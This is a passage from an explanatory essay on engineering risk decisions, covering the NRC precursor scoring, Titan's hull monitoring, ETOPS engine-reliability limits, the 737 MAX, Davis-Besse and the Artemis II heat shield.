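As a simplified example, suppose that a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. The plant has two emergency generators, each of which fails one in every 50 times it is needed. If both fail, there is a one in ten chance that staff cannot restore power before the core overheats. If the generators fail independently, the conditional probability of core damage is 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10, or one in 25,000. If one generator was already broken when the storm arrived, the probability rises to 1/50 × 1/10, or one in 500. Core damage was therefore 50 times as likely in the second case, even if the storm ended harmlessly in both.

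Analysts can also score a fault when the broken equipment was never needed. If one generator was broken for a month and the plant loses grid power about once in 30 years, the chance of losing grid power during that month was about one in 360. Multiplying this by the increase in conditional probability, from one in 25,000 to one in 500, gives an added risk of about five in a million. The regulator's real models cover many more ways for equipment to fail, including faults that could disable both generators at once.

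Under the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, a fault of this second kind counts as a precursor if it adds at least one in 1,000,000 to the probability of core damage. An "important" precursor scores at least one in 10,000, and a "significant" precursor at least one in 1,000. The generator fault would therefore be a precursor, and the storm with one generator broken would be a significant precursor.

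For events that disturb the plant, such as a loss of grid power, the lowest threshold can be higher. Analysts calculate the conditional probability of core damage if that plant lost its normal feedwater supply and its main means of removing heat, with its safety equipment intact. If this probability is above one in 1,000,000, it becomes the threshold. This keeps routine reactor shutdowns, which are much less dangerous, off the list.

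NRC staff screen out most event reports before scoring them. Of the 165 reports that plants sent in 2024, the staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24 (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the industry, reports that only 262 of 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005 scored above one in 1,000,000. Twenty-six scored above one in 1,000, and three above one in ten.

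One of those three was the fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Workers using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to material around the plant's electrical cables, and the fire disabled much of the equipment for cooling one of the reactors. Operators managed to keep the core covered with water, so a count of damaged cores would have left out the fire. Its precursor score corresponds to a more than one in ten chance of core damage.

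This method has an advantage over NASA's labels because a repeated fault does not score lower just for having been survived before. The regulator also does the scoring, so the operator cannot approve its own exception, although the operator must still report the event.

The scores depend on the models behind them. If analysts have missed a path to an accident, an event that completes most of that path may get a very low score. The shuttle's foam would have been hard to score correctly in 1992, because people wrongly believed that foam could not puncture the wing's leading edge. The method also works best for a well-studied type of machine with known safeguards, and a company with one experimental vehicle may have no model of how that vehicle fails.

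### The monitor on Titan's hull

OceanGate, an American company, operated Titan, a submersible that took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, 3,840 metres down. Titan had reached the wreck 13 times before it imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people on board, including the company's chief executive, Stockton Rush.

Most deep-diving submersibles have spherical hulls of steel or titanium. The main part of Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder about five inches thick, which OceanGate's contractors made in five layers glued together. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found in *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) that OceanGate had never tested a hull made this way to destruction, even at a smaller scale. A pressure test to the equivalent of 4,200 metres showed that the new hull could survive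 about 9 per cent deeper than the wreck of the Titanic, but not how many dives it would last.

OceanGate therefore had no sound basis for a limit on the number of dives, and relied on sensors to warn it when the hull was wearing out. Eight acoustic sensors monitored the hull for the sound of tiny cracks forming, and counted each sound above a set level as a "hit". Thirty hits in a dive produced a yellow warning, and at 50 the pilot was supposed to abandon the dive. Strain gauges at eight places measured how much the hull deformed around its circumference and along its length. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (June 2026) explains that OceanGate meant to study the strain data after each dive and use the acoustic system as an immediate alarm.

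The acoustic alarm levels had a poor baseline. OceanGate had based them on small test models and on its first full-size hull, which it scrapped after finding a crack. All of these had been made differently from the hull that went to the Titanic. The count also restarted at zero on every dive, so a hull that produced 25 hits each time would never set off a warning. Three of the eight acoustic sensors registered no events in the 2022 dive data.

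On 15 July 2022, as Titan was coming up at the end of its 80th dive (a count that included the dives of the scrapped hull), people inside it and in a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. At about the same time, the sensors recorded a burst of acoustic activity and the readings from some strain gauges jumped. Staff and customers were told that the hull had shifted in its metal frame. Rush looked at the data and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens".

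Titan made three more dives that month, two of them to the wreck. On earlier dives, strain had risen linearly with depth, because water pressure does too. From dive 81 onwards, some gauges no longer showed this linear rise in roughly the first 500 metres. At greater depths they behaved as before, so the NTSB's investigators concluded that the gauges were still working and the hull had changed.

The NTSB concluded that the bang probably came from layers of the hull separating (delamination). Near the surface, the separated layers could respond to pressure differently from an undamaged hull, but deeper down they responded much like one. The clearest evidence of damage was therefore in the shallow part of the dive, where the hull was under the least stress. Separated layers are also thinner and buckle more easily than a solid wall, so normal readings at depth did not mean the hull was as strong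 as before.

OceanGate was poorly placed to see the change in Titan's strain data after dive 80 because its staff plotted strain and depth against time. The timing varied from dive to dive, which made the charts difficult to compare. The change became visible when the NTSB plotted strain directly against depth, a standard way to study how a material responds to stress.

People who saw the data still disagreed about its importance. Good Morning America's *NTSB engineer says Titan submersible's carbon-fiber hull showed 'anomalies'* reports testimony that readings from four of eight gauges had changed and did not return to normal on later dives. OceanGate's former engineering director described a minor "shift". Movement in the frame might have explained the noise, but that became less convincing once the hull kept responding differently. That evidence was available after dive 81, before Titan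 returned to the wreck on dive 82.

OceanGate also had a warning in 2019, when people aboard Titan heard cracking sounds on several dives and an employee later found a crack in its first hull. The company's first director of engineering refused to approve that year's expedition. OceanGate cancelled it, but he also lost his job. The second hull had a coating and outer shell that made it impractical to look for cracks, and staff told investigators that ultrasonic inspection was impractical or impossible. OceanGate therefore could not easily rule out damage after the bang. The NTSB concluded that the company should have taken Titan out of service immediately.

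Rush could make that choice almost alone. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), he was effectively the company's safety officer and main pilot as well as its chief executive, and its board did little to restrain him. A contractor passed on customers' worries about the bang and raised other safety concerns of her own. A director told her that she had "a bad attitude", and the company sent her home before her contract ended. Nobody independent of Rush had both the job of interpreting the monitor's data and the power to stop the dives.

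The U.S. Coast Guard listed OceanGate's excessive reliance on its monitoring system, and its failure to analyse the data properly, among the main causes of the disaster. The company used the sensors to justify continuing to use a hull whose service life it had not established. The sensors could have been useful as an extra safeguard on a hull design that engineers had already tested to failure, because the company would then have known what dangerous readings looked like.

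The system also missed much of what happened to the hull between dives, because it ran only during dives and did not count hits at the surface. Titan spent much of the next winter outdoors in Newfoundland, where any water in the hull could have frozen and expanded. In 2023 a ship towed it for about 2,900 nautical miles across open ocean, whereas the previous year's ship had carried it on deck. On 12 June, during an aborted dive, waves repeatedly lifted Titan's bow and slammed it onto the launching platform. Customers worried that this had damaged the hull, but the U.S. Coast Guard found no record of an inspection afterwards.

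Investigators differ somewhat on how the damage progressed. The NTSB thinks the hull suffered further damage of unknown origin after dive 82, while the Transportation Safety Board of Canada thinks the hull probably failed progressively, as each dive added to the damage. The strain data cannot settle the matter, because Titan made no deep dives in 2023 before the last one, and the implosion destroyed that dive's records.

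Titan imploded at about 3,350 metres, shallower than it had gone on each earlier visit to the wreck. OceanGate had relied on the acoustic alarm to warn the pilot in time to surface, but had never shown by testing that it would do so consistently. The Canadian investigators concluded that the alarm did not work as intended on the final dive.

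## Extending a limit as service experience accumulates

Until the mid-1980s, American rules kept almost all two-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport. Airlines now fly them over oceans three hours or more from the nearest usable runway. The FAA extended the limit in stages, and for the later stages it published in advance how reliable the engines had to be. The programme is called ETOPS, originally short for "extended range operation with two-engine airplanes". Airlines that wanted longer routes had to persuade a regulator, whereas OceanGate's chief executive could decide for himself to keep diving after the bang in Titan's hull.

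### From 60 minutes to 180

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but it loses all thrust if the second also fails. After the first failure the crew diverts to the nearest suitable airport, and a longer diversion gives the second engine more time to fail. According to the FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985), airlines in 1936 had to show that they had usable airfields at intervals of 100 miles along a route. A later rule required routes to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of an airfield, on one engine in still air, unless the FAA authorised more.

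Jet engines proved much more reliable than piston engines. In 1977 the FAA allowed some twin-engine airliners in the Caribbean to fly up to 75 minutes from an airport, and in June 1985 it published guidance for approvals of up to 120 minutes, which opened routes between the United States and Europe. Airlines had a strong commercial reason to want these approvals, because a twin-engine Boeing 767 flying from Boston to Paris burned about 3.2 tonnes less fuel an hour than a three-engine Lockheed TriStar. Trans World Airlines began flying 767s on that route in February 1985, so the earliest approval came before the guidance was published.

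The 1985 guidance also set no required failure rate. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) describes the early method as "fix all problems", in which staff reviewed an engine's problems in service and made fixing them a condition of approval. As new problems appeared, staff demanded more modifications, and airlines began to object that they had no say in them. In December 1988 the FAA raised the maximum to 180 minutes and introduced a target rate for in-flight engine shutdowns, which let its staff judge whether a new problem was serious enough to justify a change. From 1990 they imposed new requirements on approved aircraft only through formal safety directives, and only if the fleet was missing its target or another unsafe condition had arisen.

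Approval also depended on experience. The FAA's *Appendix K* requires 250,000 engine-hours of worldwide service for each combination of aircraft and engine, although the FAA can accept fewer if the manufacturer offers other evidence. Under the 1988 guidance, a combination normally spent a year in service at 120 minutes before it could qualify for 180. Each airline needed 12 months' experience with the aircraft before flying 120-minute routes, and another 12 months on those routes before moving to 180.

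If a fleet flew 250,000 hours without a shutdown, the rule of three would put the 95 per cent upper bound on its shutdown rate at 0.012 per 1,000 hours. Five shutdowns in that time would give a measured rate of 0.02, the target for 180 minutes, but an upper bound of about 0.042. A fleet that only just meets the target after the minimum experience could therefore have a true shutdown rate about twice the measured one. This is a good reason to require another year of flying before extending the limit again.

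### Counting shutdowns

The FAA's current limits for manufacturers are in *ETOPS reporting requirements* (14 CFR 21.4), and its limits for airlines are in *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS* (14 CFR 121.374). Both sets use the number of in-flight shutdowns per hour of engine operation over the past 12 months.

| Longest approved diversion | Limit for the world fleet, per 1,000 engine-hours | Rate above which an airline must review its operations |
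|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, falling to 0.02 once all the airlines have made the required fixes | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Aircraft and engine manufacturers measure the rate across the world fleet, including aircraft that never fly far from an airport. They normally report it to the FAA every month. If it rises too high, they must tell airlines what to repair or do differently. The FAA can make those repairs compulsory or withdraw the approval for that combination of aircraft and engine.

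Each airline measures its own rate. It must report every unplanned shutdown within 96 hours and investigate the cause, even when its rate is low. If the rate goes above the figure in the last column, the airline must also look for causes shared by several shutdowns and for systematic errors in its operations. It has 30 days to report its findings and any corrective action.

An airline does not automatically lose its approval by exceeding a shutdown rate, mainly because the rates for small fleets are erratic. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) gives the example of an airline with 100 twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day. Its engines run for 730,000 hours a year, so it can have seven shutdowns in that time and still be below 0.01 per 1,000 hours. A single shutdown would put an airline with ten such aircraft at 0.014 for a year.

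The higher triggers for airlines only partly solve this problem. If the true rate is 0.01, the airline with ten aircraft has about a one in six chance of at least two shutdowns in a year, which would put it above the 0.02 trigger for the longest routes. For the airline with 100 aircraft, the chance of exceeding the same trigger is less than one in 100. Because shutdown rates in small fleets vary so much by chance, a review is a reasonable response, whereas automatic revocation would punish many small airlines for bad luck. If an investigation finds a systematic problem, the FAA can shorten the airline's permitted diversion time or revoke its approval until the airline corrects the problem.

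### The chance of losing both engines

Shutdown rates matter because they allow engineers to estimate the risk of a double failure, which is far too rare to measure directly. Take a ten-hour flight with two engines, each with a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, and assume that the aircraft is always three hours from an airport:

- Chance that one engine shuts down: 20 engine-hours × 0.00002 = 0.0004
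- Chance that the other fails during the diversion: 3 hours × 0.00002 = 0.00006
- Chance of both: 0.0004 × 0.00006 = 0.000000024, or about 2.4 in 100 million

To show this by testing alone, airlines would have to complete about 125 million such flights without a double failure. The calculation requires only a count of single shutdowns, which happen often enough to measure.

When the FAA allowed longer diversions, it also required a lower rate of engine shutdowns, and by the same arithmetic the lower rate more than offset the added risk. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours and a two-hour diversion, the chance of a double failure on a ten-hour flight is 10 in 100 million. At 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 hours and a four-hour diversion, it is 0.8 in 100 million.

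For its later rules, the FAA used an index that also took account of the length of the route:

Risk index = *L* × *D* × *E*²

Here *L* is the length of the route, *D* is the average distance to a diversion airport, and *E* is the shutdown rate. The rate is squared because two engines must fail. A route of 5,500 nautical miles, with an average distance of 800 miles to a diversion airport and a shutdown rate of 0.02, has a score of 1,760. If the rate falls to 0.01, the average distance can increase to 3,200 miles without changing the score. At that rate the FAA considered independent engine failures too unlikely to justify a limit on distance, although it still advised airlines to stay within 180 minutes of an airport whenever possible.

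If the index stays constant as engines improve, airlines use the whole improvement to fly further from land, and passengers on the longest routes get no extra safety. This is defensible if the existing risk was already low enough, as the FAA believed from the excellent service record. Someone who thought the old risk was too high would want to use some of the improvement to reduce it.

The FAA made one exception to this exchange. In 2000 it let airlines on North Pacific routes fly up to 207 minutes from an airport when weather or airport conditions ruled out the normal 180. European regulators wanted a shutdown rate of 0.01 for these flights, but the FAA kept 0.02 because it regarded them as basically 180-minute operations. In the simple calculation, the longer diversion raises the risk by 15 per cent, to about 2.8 in 100 million. The increase is small and applies only to some flights, but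 airlines did not have to offset it with more reliable engines.

### When one cause stops both engines

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Contaminated fuel can stop both engines, and so can a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. Suppose that one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine before the aircraft can land. The chance of losing both engines from a shared cause on the ten-hour flight is then 0.0004 × 0.001, or 4 in 10 million, which is about 17 times the figure for independent failures. Independent failures are the larger danger only if fewer than about one shutdown in 17,000 has a shared cause.

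Halving the engine shutdown rate cuts the chance of two independent failures by three-quarters, but it only halves the chance of two failures from a shared cause if shared causes still account for the same proportion of shutdowns. The case for quadrupling the distance therefore applies only to independent failures.

The FAA acknowledged this limitation and called shared causes, cascading failures and running out of fuel the biggest threat to long flights. An Eastern Airlines TriStar nearly lost all three of its engines after mechanics incorrectly fitted a magnetic chip detector to each. Volcanic ash over Alaska severely damaged all four engines of a Boeing 747. In a cascading failure, a worn second engine gives out because the crew has to run it harder after losing the first. The calculation above leaves this out because its failure rate for the second engine comes from hours when both engines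 were nearly always working.

Airlines must guard against the causes known to regulators that could make both engines fail. One technician generally may not work on the same critical system on both engines during a maintenance visit. If both jobs must be done in the same visit, the airline must use different technicians or have a second qualified person supervise directly, and then test the work. Airlines must also monitor engine condition to check that either engine could power the aircraft alone through a long diversion.

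Some assumptions about shared causes were questionable. The working group that drafted the later rules thought that maintenance mistakes usually became apparent early in a flight, when the aircraft would usually still be near an airport. But Defense Daily, a trade publication, cited a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 that lost oil from both engines in December 1999, hours after take-off.

The risk that a single cause will stop both engines is a weaker argument for restoring the 60-minute limit than it may seem. In August 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 ran out of fuel after a leak over the Atlantic. Its second engine stopped about 75 miles from an airport in the Azores, and the crew glided the rest of the way. An aircraft an hour from an airport may be several hundred miles away, so if both engines stop at once, it is probably too far away to glide there, even under the 60-minute limit. A closer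 airport helps most when a problem develops slowly enough for the crew to notice and divert.

Engine trouble causes only about a quarter of diversions, according to the working group's report. About half have non-technical causes, such as a passenger's illness. For approvals beyond 180 minutes, the FAA therefore bases the maximum diversion time on whichever aircraft system would run out first. Fire suppression equipment in the cargo hold, for example, must last for the whole diversion plus 15 minutes.

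### Accepting a small increase in nuclear risk

Nuclear plant owners also ask for looser limits. An owner might want 14 days to overhaul an emergency generator, instead of the 72 hours typical of technical specifications, so that the reactor can keep running during the work. Under the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, the owner can use a risk model to estimate how much the change would add to the yearly chance of core damage.

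If a requested change would raise a plant's risk of core damage by less than one in 1,000,000 a year, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regards the increase as very small and will normally consider the request. If the increase is between one in 1,000,000 and one in 100,000 a year, the NRC will consider the request only if the plant's total risk of core damage is below about one in 10,000 a year. It does not normally consider larger increases. The corresponding limits for a large, early release of radioactive material are ten times stricter. The NRC also looks at the combined effect of earlier changes, since a plant could otherwise add substantial risk through a series of small requests.

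The simplified plant used earlier to explain precursors shows how this works. It loses grid power once in 30 years. The chance that this leads to core damage is one in 25,000 with both generators available and one in 500 with only one. If the owner overhauls one generator a year and uses the full 14 days, the plant spends 11 more days a year with a single generator than it would under the 72-hour limit. The added risk is:

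11/365 × 1/30 × (1/500 − 1/25,000) ≈ 2 in 1,000,000 a year

The NRC would therefore consider the request only if the plant's total risk was low enough. If the owner asked for seven days instead, the increase would be about 0.7 in 1,000,000, which is in the lowest band.

This approach is more transparent than holding a risk index constant, because the owner has to state the increase and the regulator has to accept it. But the calculated increase depends heavily on what the analysts include in the model. For example, they might overlook a flood that could cut off the grid and disable one of the generators. If the flood came while the other generator was being overhauled, the plant would have no emergency power. The extra 11 days would then be considerably more dangerous than calculated, and the analysts would not find the mistake by estimating generator reliability more precisely.

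For this reason the NRC does not approve a change on the number alone. The change must also preserve *defence in depth*, which is the use of several independent layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one. Engineers consider whether the plant would still have enough backup equipment, whether one cause could disable several layers, and whether staff would have to perform flawlessly to make up for missing hardware. In the generator case, they might ask for a portable generator on high ground during the overhaul, which would help in a flood that nobody had modelled. The owner must also maintain adequate safety margins and monitor the effects of the change.

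The defence-in-depth test partly answers the objection that the model may omit the mechanism that matters. It has no pass mark, and the engineers who apply it may overlook the same things as those who built the model. Its main advantage is that it can justify a precaution before anyone has worked out the probability of the accident that the precaution would prevent.

### What makes an extension defensible

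An operator needs a measure that it cannot easily reinterpret. The parties argued over definitions even for engine shutdowns, which are fairly clear events. In its 2007 rule, the FAA decided to count a shutdown if a pilot briefly switched an engine off and on again, but not if the engine's controls restarted it automatically. It also excluded cases where an engine kept running but did not produce the thrust the crew wanted.

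Defense Daily described a related loophole in which a crew could reduce a troubled engine to idle to keep a shutdown off the airline's record, at the risk of a worse failure later. Defense Daily suggested tracking a second rate that included idled engines. Airlines must report loss of thrust control separately, so the FAA has some of this information, but the published limits still apply only to shutdowns.

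The measurements must also come from many hours of comparable use. Twin-engine airliners made fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004, and the same engines flew many more hours on ordinary routes. Manufacturers used this experience to find and correct faults. Before the programme began, the FAA thought 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours was the best the industry could achieve, but rates later fell to 0.01 or lower. OceanGate, by contrast, had only Titan's own dives to learn from, because no other vessel had a comparable hull.

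The FAA relaxed this condition for the Boeing 777. Special conditions issued in 1994 allowed the aircraft to qualify for 180 minutes as soon as it was certified, without the usual service record (FAA, 2003). Boeing had to carry out demanding ground and flight tests and show that it had eliminated the design flaws known from earlier aircraft. Under the current version of this route, the manufacturer must track and resolve problems for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours. Approval without a service record is reasonable for a new aircraft that closely resembles well-understood ones, but it would be much harder to justify for a technology without such predecessors.

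An extension is also safer if the regulator can reverse it. The FAA can shorten an airline's permitted diversion time without grounding its aircraft. But reversal probably becomes more expensive as airlines replace three- and four-engine aircraft with twins and build their schedules around direct routes. The airports that airlines would need under a shorter limit can also close. By 2007 the American military had abandoned long-standing diversion airfields at Adak, in the Aleutian Islands, and on Wake Island in the Pacific. A regulator that wants to be able to tighten a limit may therefore have to protect the facilities that airlines would need under the old one.

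Finally, someone who does not benefit from the extension has to approve it. Manufacturers and airlines collect the shutdown figures and gain from longer routes, so the FAA's role is an important check. However, the FAA was not completely independent of the industry. The working group that developed proposals for the 2007 rule had more than 50 members, many from airlines and manufacturers, though pilots' unions and groups supporting the families of accident victims also took part. The FAA published the group's proposals largely unchanged.

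One proposal would have dropped the requirement for three independent electrical generators on new aircraft approved for 180 minutes or less. The group had accepted this compromise to reach consensus. The Air Line Pilots Association was the only organisation to object in the public comments, and the FAA restored the requirement in the final rule.

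## Deciding whether to keep operating after an unexpected result

The FAA and the airlines could agree on the evidence for each ETOPS extension before anyone flew farther from land. But after an unexpected result, an operator has to decide what to do while the cause is still in doubt and, usually, while customers are waiting. It can stop operating, restrict how it uses the system, continue while it prepares a fix, or accept the problem as a lasting risk.

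Stopping operation protects people while engineers investigate, but it is expensive and can expose them to other dangers, for example if passengers travel by road because their flights are grounded. Restricting operation costs less but works only if the operator knows which conditions cause the problem. An operator that continues while it prepares a fix risks a serious accident before the fix is ready, so the length of the wait matters as much as the yearly risk. Accepting the problem and continuing without a fix requires the strongest evidence, because the risk continues indefinitely.

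Operators often combine these options. During Artemis I, NASA's 2022 flight of the Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew, switches in the capsule's power system opened 24 times without a recorded command. *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), a report by the agency's inspector general, says investigators attributed the openings to radiation. NASA changed the software and planned to train the crew of the next flight to respond, but it did not install a permanent hardware fix. The Orion programme accepted the higher risk for that flight only.

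### What the written argument must contain

A *rationale for continued operation* is a written argument that a system can keep operating despite an anomaly. NASA calls it a flight rationale. It needs to explain how the anomaly occurs, give evidence that the problem will stay within known limits, describe what would happen if that evidence is wrong, and include an expiry date.

The mechanism is the physical explanation for the anomaly. A good explanation also covers why the damage did not occur in other places or on other days, so engineers can test it. OceanGate's staff attributed the bang in Titan's hull to a shift in the frame, but they did not check whether this fitted the strain readings from the next dive.

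A problem is bounded if engineers can say how much worse it could get under the conditions the system will face next, and can show that the system would survive if it got that bad. Surviving the problem once doesn't establish a bound, because engineers also need to know how close the system came to failing. Finding that out usually requires testing parts until they break.

To describe the consequences, the operator assumes that the bound is wrong and considers whether anything else would prevent a disaster, whether the people on board could detect the problem in time to escape, and who would be hurt. An operator may reasonably accept a poorly supported bound on a fault that would delay a flight, but not on one that would destroy the aircraft.

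A temporary exception can expire on a calendar date, after a number of flights or when a repaired part arrives. To extend it, the operator must justify it again using whatever it has learned since. An American reactor, for example, may run for 72 hours with a broken emergency generator. Without an expiry date, a temporary exception can become normal practice merely because nobody reviews it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

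On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the aircraft's nose was much too high. In response, software called MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, and did so again each time the pilots corrected it. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors of this kind, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

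The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 7 November it issued an emergency directive that gave airlines three days to add instructions to their flight manuals. If the nose kept dropping, pilots were to counter it with the electric trim switches and then cut power to the motor that moved the tail.

FAA staff then estimated the risk of leaving the design as it was. They multiplied the expected amount of flying by the expected rate of the fault and the chance that it would end in a fatal accident. For a projected fleet of about 4,800 aircraft flying for several decades, they estimated about 15 further fatal accidents, or one every two or three years. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes, made the estimate public at a hearing in December 2019.

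DeFazio also said the calculation assumed that 99 of every 100 crews would follow the directive and respond correctly within ten seconds, despite the many alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The figure of 15 accidents therefore already included the expected benefit of the FAA's interim measure.

Rough arithmetic suggests why waiting might have looked tolerable. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 accidents would amount to about one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. If 350 aircraft flew for ten months while Boeing finished the software, they would accumulate about 290 such years, with a roughly 3 per cent chance of another crash.

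But this figure is proportional to the share of crews expected to fail. If one crew in ten failed, instead of one in 100, the expected number of crashes in those ten months would rise to 0.3, and the chance of at least one crash would rise to about 26 per cent. If half failed, the chance would be nearly 80 per cent.

The FAA had little evidence for a failure rate of one in 100. By the end of November 2018, Indonesian investigators had reported that another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before the crash and landed safely. One of the two crews known to have faced the fault had therefore lost the aircraft. Neither crew had read the directive, so a failure rate of one in two would have been too pessimistic for crews who had. Still, the FAA could have tested a sample of ordinary airline pilots in simulators, with all the alarms sounding, before it relied on pilots to handle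 the fault. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had not simulated those alarms when it originally tested how pilots would respond to MCAS.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing all 157 people on board. The crew cut power to the tail motor, as the directive instructed, but at high speed they could not move the tail back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. China grounded the model the next day. On 12 March the FAA said it had found no basis for grounding it, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to stop flights. The FAA grounded the fleet on 13 March, after new evidence linked the two crashes, and kept it out of service until November 2020.

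The decision to keep the aircraft flying was weak even without hindsight. The FAA understood the mechanism fairly well and had a fix on the way, but its bound on the risk depended on a guess about how pilots would perform, and a wrong guess would mean losing an airliner. Passengers did not know they were relying on that guess. Grounding about 300 aircraft would have been costly, and a lesser restriction was hard to devise because a sensor could fail on any flight.

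### The Davis-Besse reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced a similar choice in 2001 over Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Inspectors at another plant had found cracks running around nozzles, the metal tubes that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. If such a crack grew far enough, the pressure inside the vessel could eject the nozzle and let cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December.

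Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to keep the reactor running until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of December 2001, but the agency agreed to let it run until 16 February. In return, FirstEnergy promised to run the reactor slightly cooler and keep backup equipment available.

When workers inspected the lid, they found cracked nozzles and, more seriously, a cavity where boric acid in the leaking coolant had corroded through more than six inches of steel. At the bottom of the cavity, only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held back the pressure. The NRC's precursor programme later estimated the conditional probability of core damage at about six in 1,000, well above its threshold for a significant precursor.

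Nobody at the NRC knew about the cavity when it agreed to the extension, so the cavity alone doesn't show that the decision was wrong. The agency also had misleading information. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and acknowledged that employees had made false statements about earlier inspections.

The case for waiting was still weak, even judged only on the hazard the NRC knew about. Boric acid deposits had prevented a full inspection of the lid, so the agency could not tell how far any cracks had grown. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant. The NRC had instead used its guidance on licence changes, and had not always followed it. It underestimated the risk, but even its estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted.

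The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2002 that the agency had, in effect, required absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, and that the cost to FirstEnergy had heavily influenced its decision. The NRC's chairman disputed this. But the rules required reasonable assurance that the plant was safe, and the NRC could not have had that assurance because nobody had properly examined the reactor lid.

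A shutdown also lets engineers look for problems they did not suspect, an advantage that a risk calculation leaves out. At Davis-Besse, the NRC was worried about cracks, and the inspection for them led workers to corrosion that the analysis had not included. Restricting operation instead would deal only with the mechanism engineers already had in mind.

### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA had more time to deal with another surprise from Artemis I. Orion's heat shield is a disc 16.5 feet across, covered with 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material designed to char and wear away gradually during re-entry. NASA's inspector general reported that charred material had instead cracked and broken off in more than 100 places. The cabin stayed cool and a crew would have survived, but the inspector general warned that repeated losses of material could expose the capsule to the heat, and that the debris was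 large enough to have made a parachute fail.

In December 2024 NASA attributed the damage to Orion's heat shield to trapped gas. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen again and then made its final descent, a manoeuvre called a skip entry that lets the capsule travel further to its landing site. While the capsule was higher up, the outside of the shield heated more slowly, but the hot shield material underneath, called Avcoat, kept producing gas. Porous char did not form fast enough to let the gas out, so pressure built up and cracked the Avcoat.

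Before the flight, engineers had tested the skip on the ground at much higher heating rates, which produced porous char that let the gas escape. The test therefore did not reveal the weakness, even though it looked more severe than service, as had happened with the Comet's cabin.

The evidence for the mechanism was strong. Investigators took about 200 samples from the shield and ran 121 tests. They reproduced the cracking once the test heating matched the heating in flight, and they found that the few naturally porous areas had not cracked. An independent review panel agreed with NASA about the cause.

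The Artemis II capsule already had its heat shield. About 6 per cent of the Artemis I shield had been permeable to gas, but the Artemis II shield had no permeable areas (Wattles 2026, *NASA is about to send people to the moon in a spacecraft*). NASA had made that change before Artemis I flew, to make it easier to check the bond between the shield and the capsule. Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry* reports that replacing the shield would have delayed the mission by 18 months or more. NASA also argued that a new manufacturing process would bring its own uncertainties.

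The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024) explains that NASA chose to limit the distance Orion could travel between entering the atmosphere and the end of heating to 1,775 nautical miles. This shortened the skip, so the outer char stayed hot and porous. The limit also removed about half of each launch window and left the capsule less able to steer around bad weather. Months earlier, the inspector general had warned that a new path might worsen the char loss or introduce new ways to fail.

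### Camarda's objections and the replies

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher, became the most prominent critic of the decision. NASA invited him to a meeting about it on 8 January 2026, and he says the agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, opened the meeting by declaring the matter settled. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Camarda (2026) focused on the computer model NASA used to predict cracking. Engineers had calibrated it on flat samples four to six inches across. The model could indicate when a crack might start, but not how the crack would grow or whether a large piece would break away, so Camarda argued that NASA could not claim to have bounded the problem.

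Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had served on the independent review panel and had serious doubts until that January. He conceded that the model could not predict crack growth. But he told Wattles that its predictions agreed with laboratory tests and that it correctly reproduced the conditions that had cracked the Artemis I shield. This is a partial answer, because reproducing a flight whose results are known is easier than predicting the next one.

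Camarda also questioned whether the skip was the main cause. He cited a chart from NASA's engineering and safety centre, which he said showed that 40 to 45 per cent of the medium and large pieces had come off during the first burst of heating, before the capsule rose again. If so, a shorter skip would do little to protect the shield. But an engineer familiar with the investigation told Spaceflight Now that the pieces came off during the second descent. NASA had kept most of the independent panel's report from the public, so outsiders could not easily check either account.

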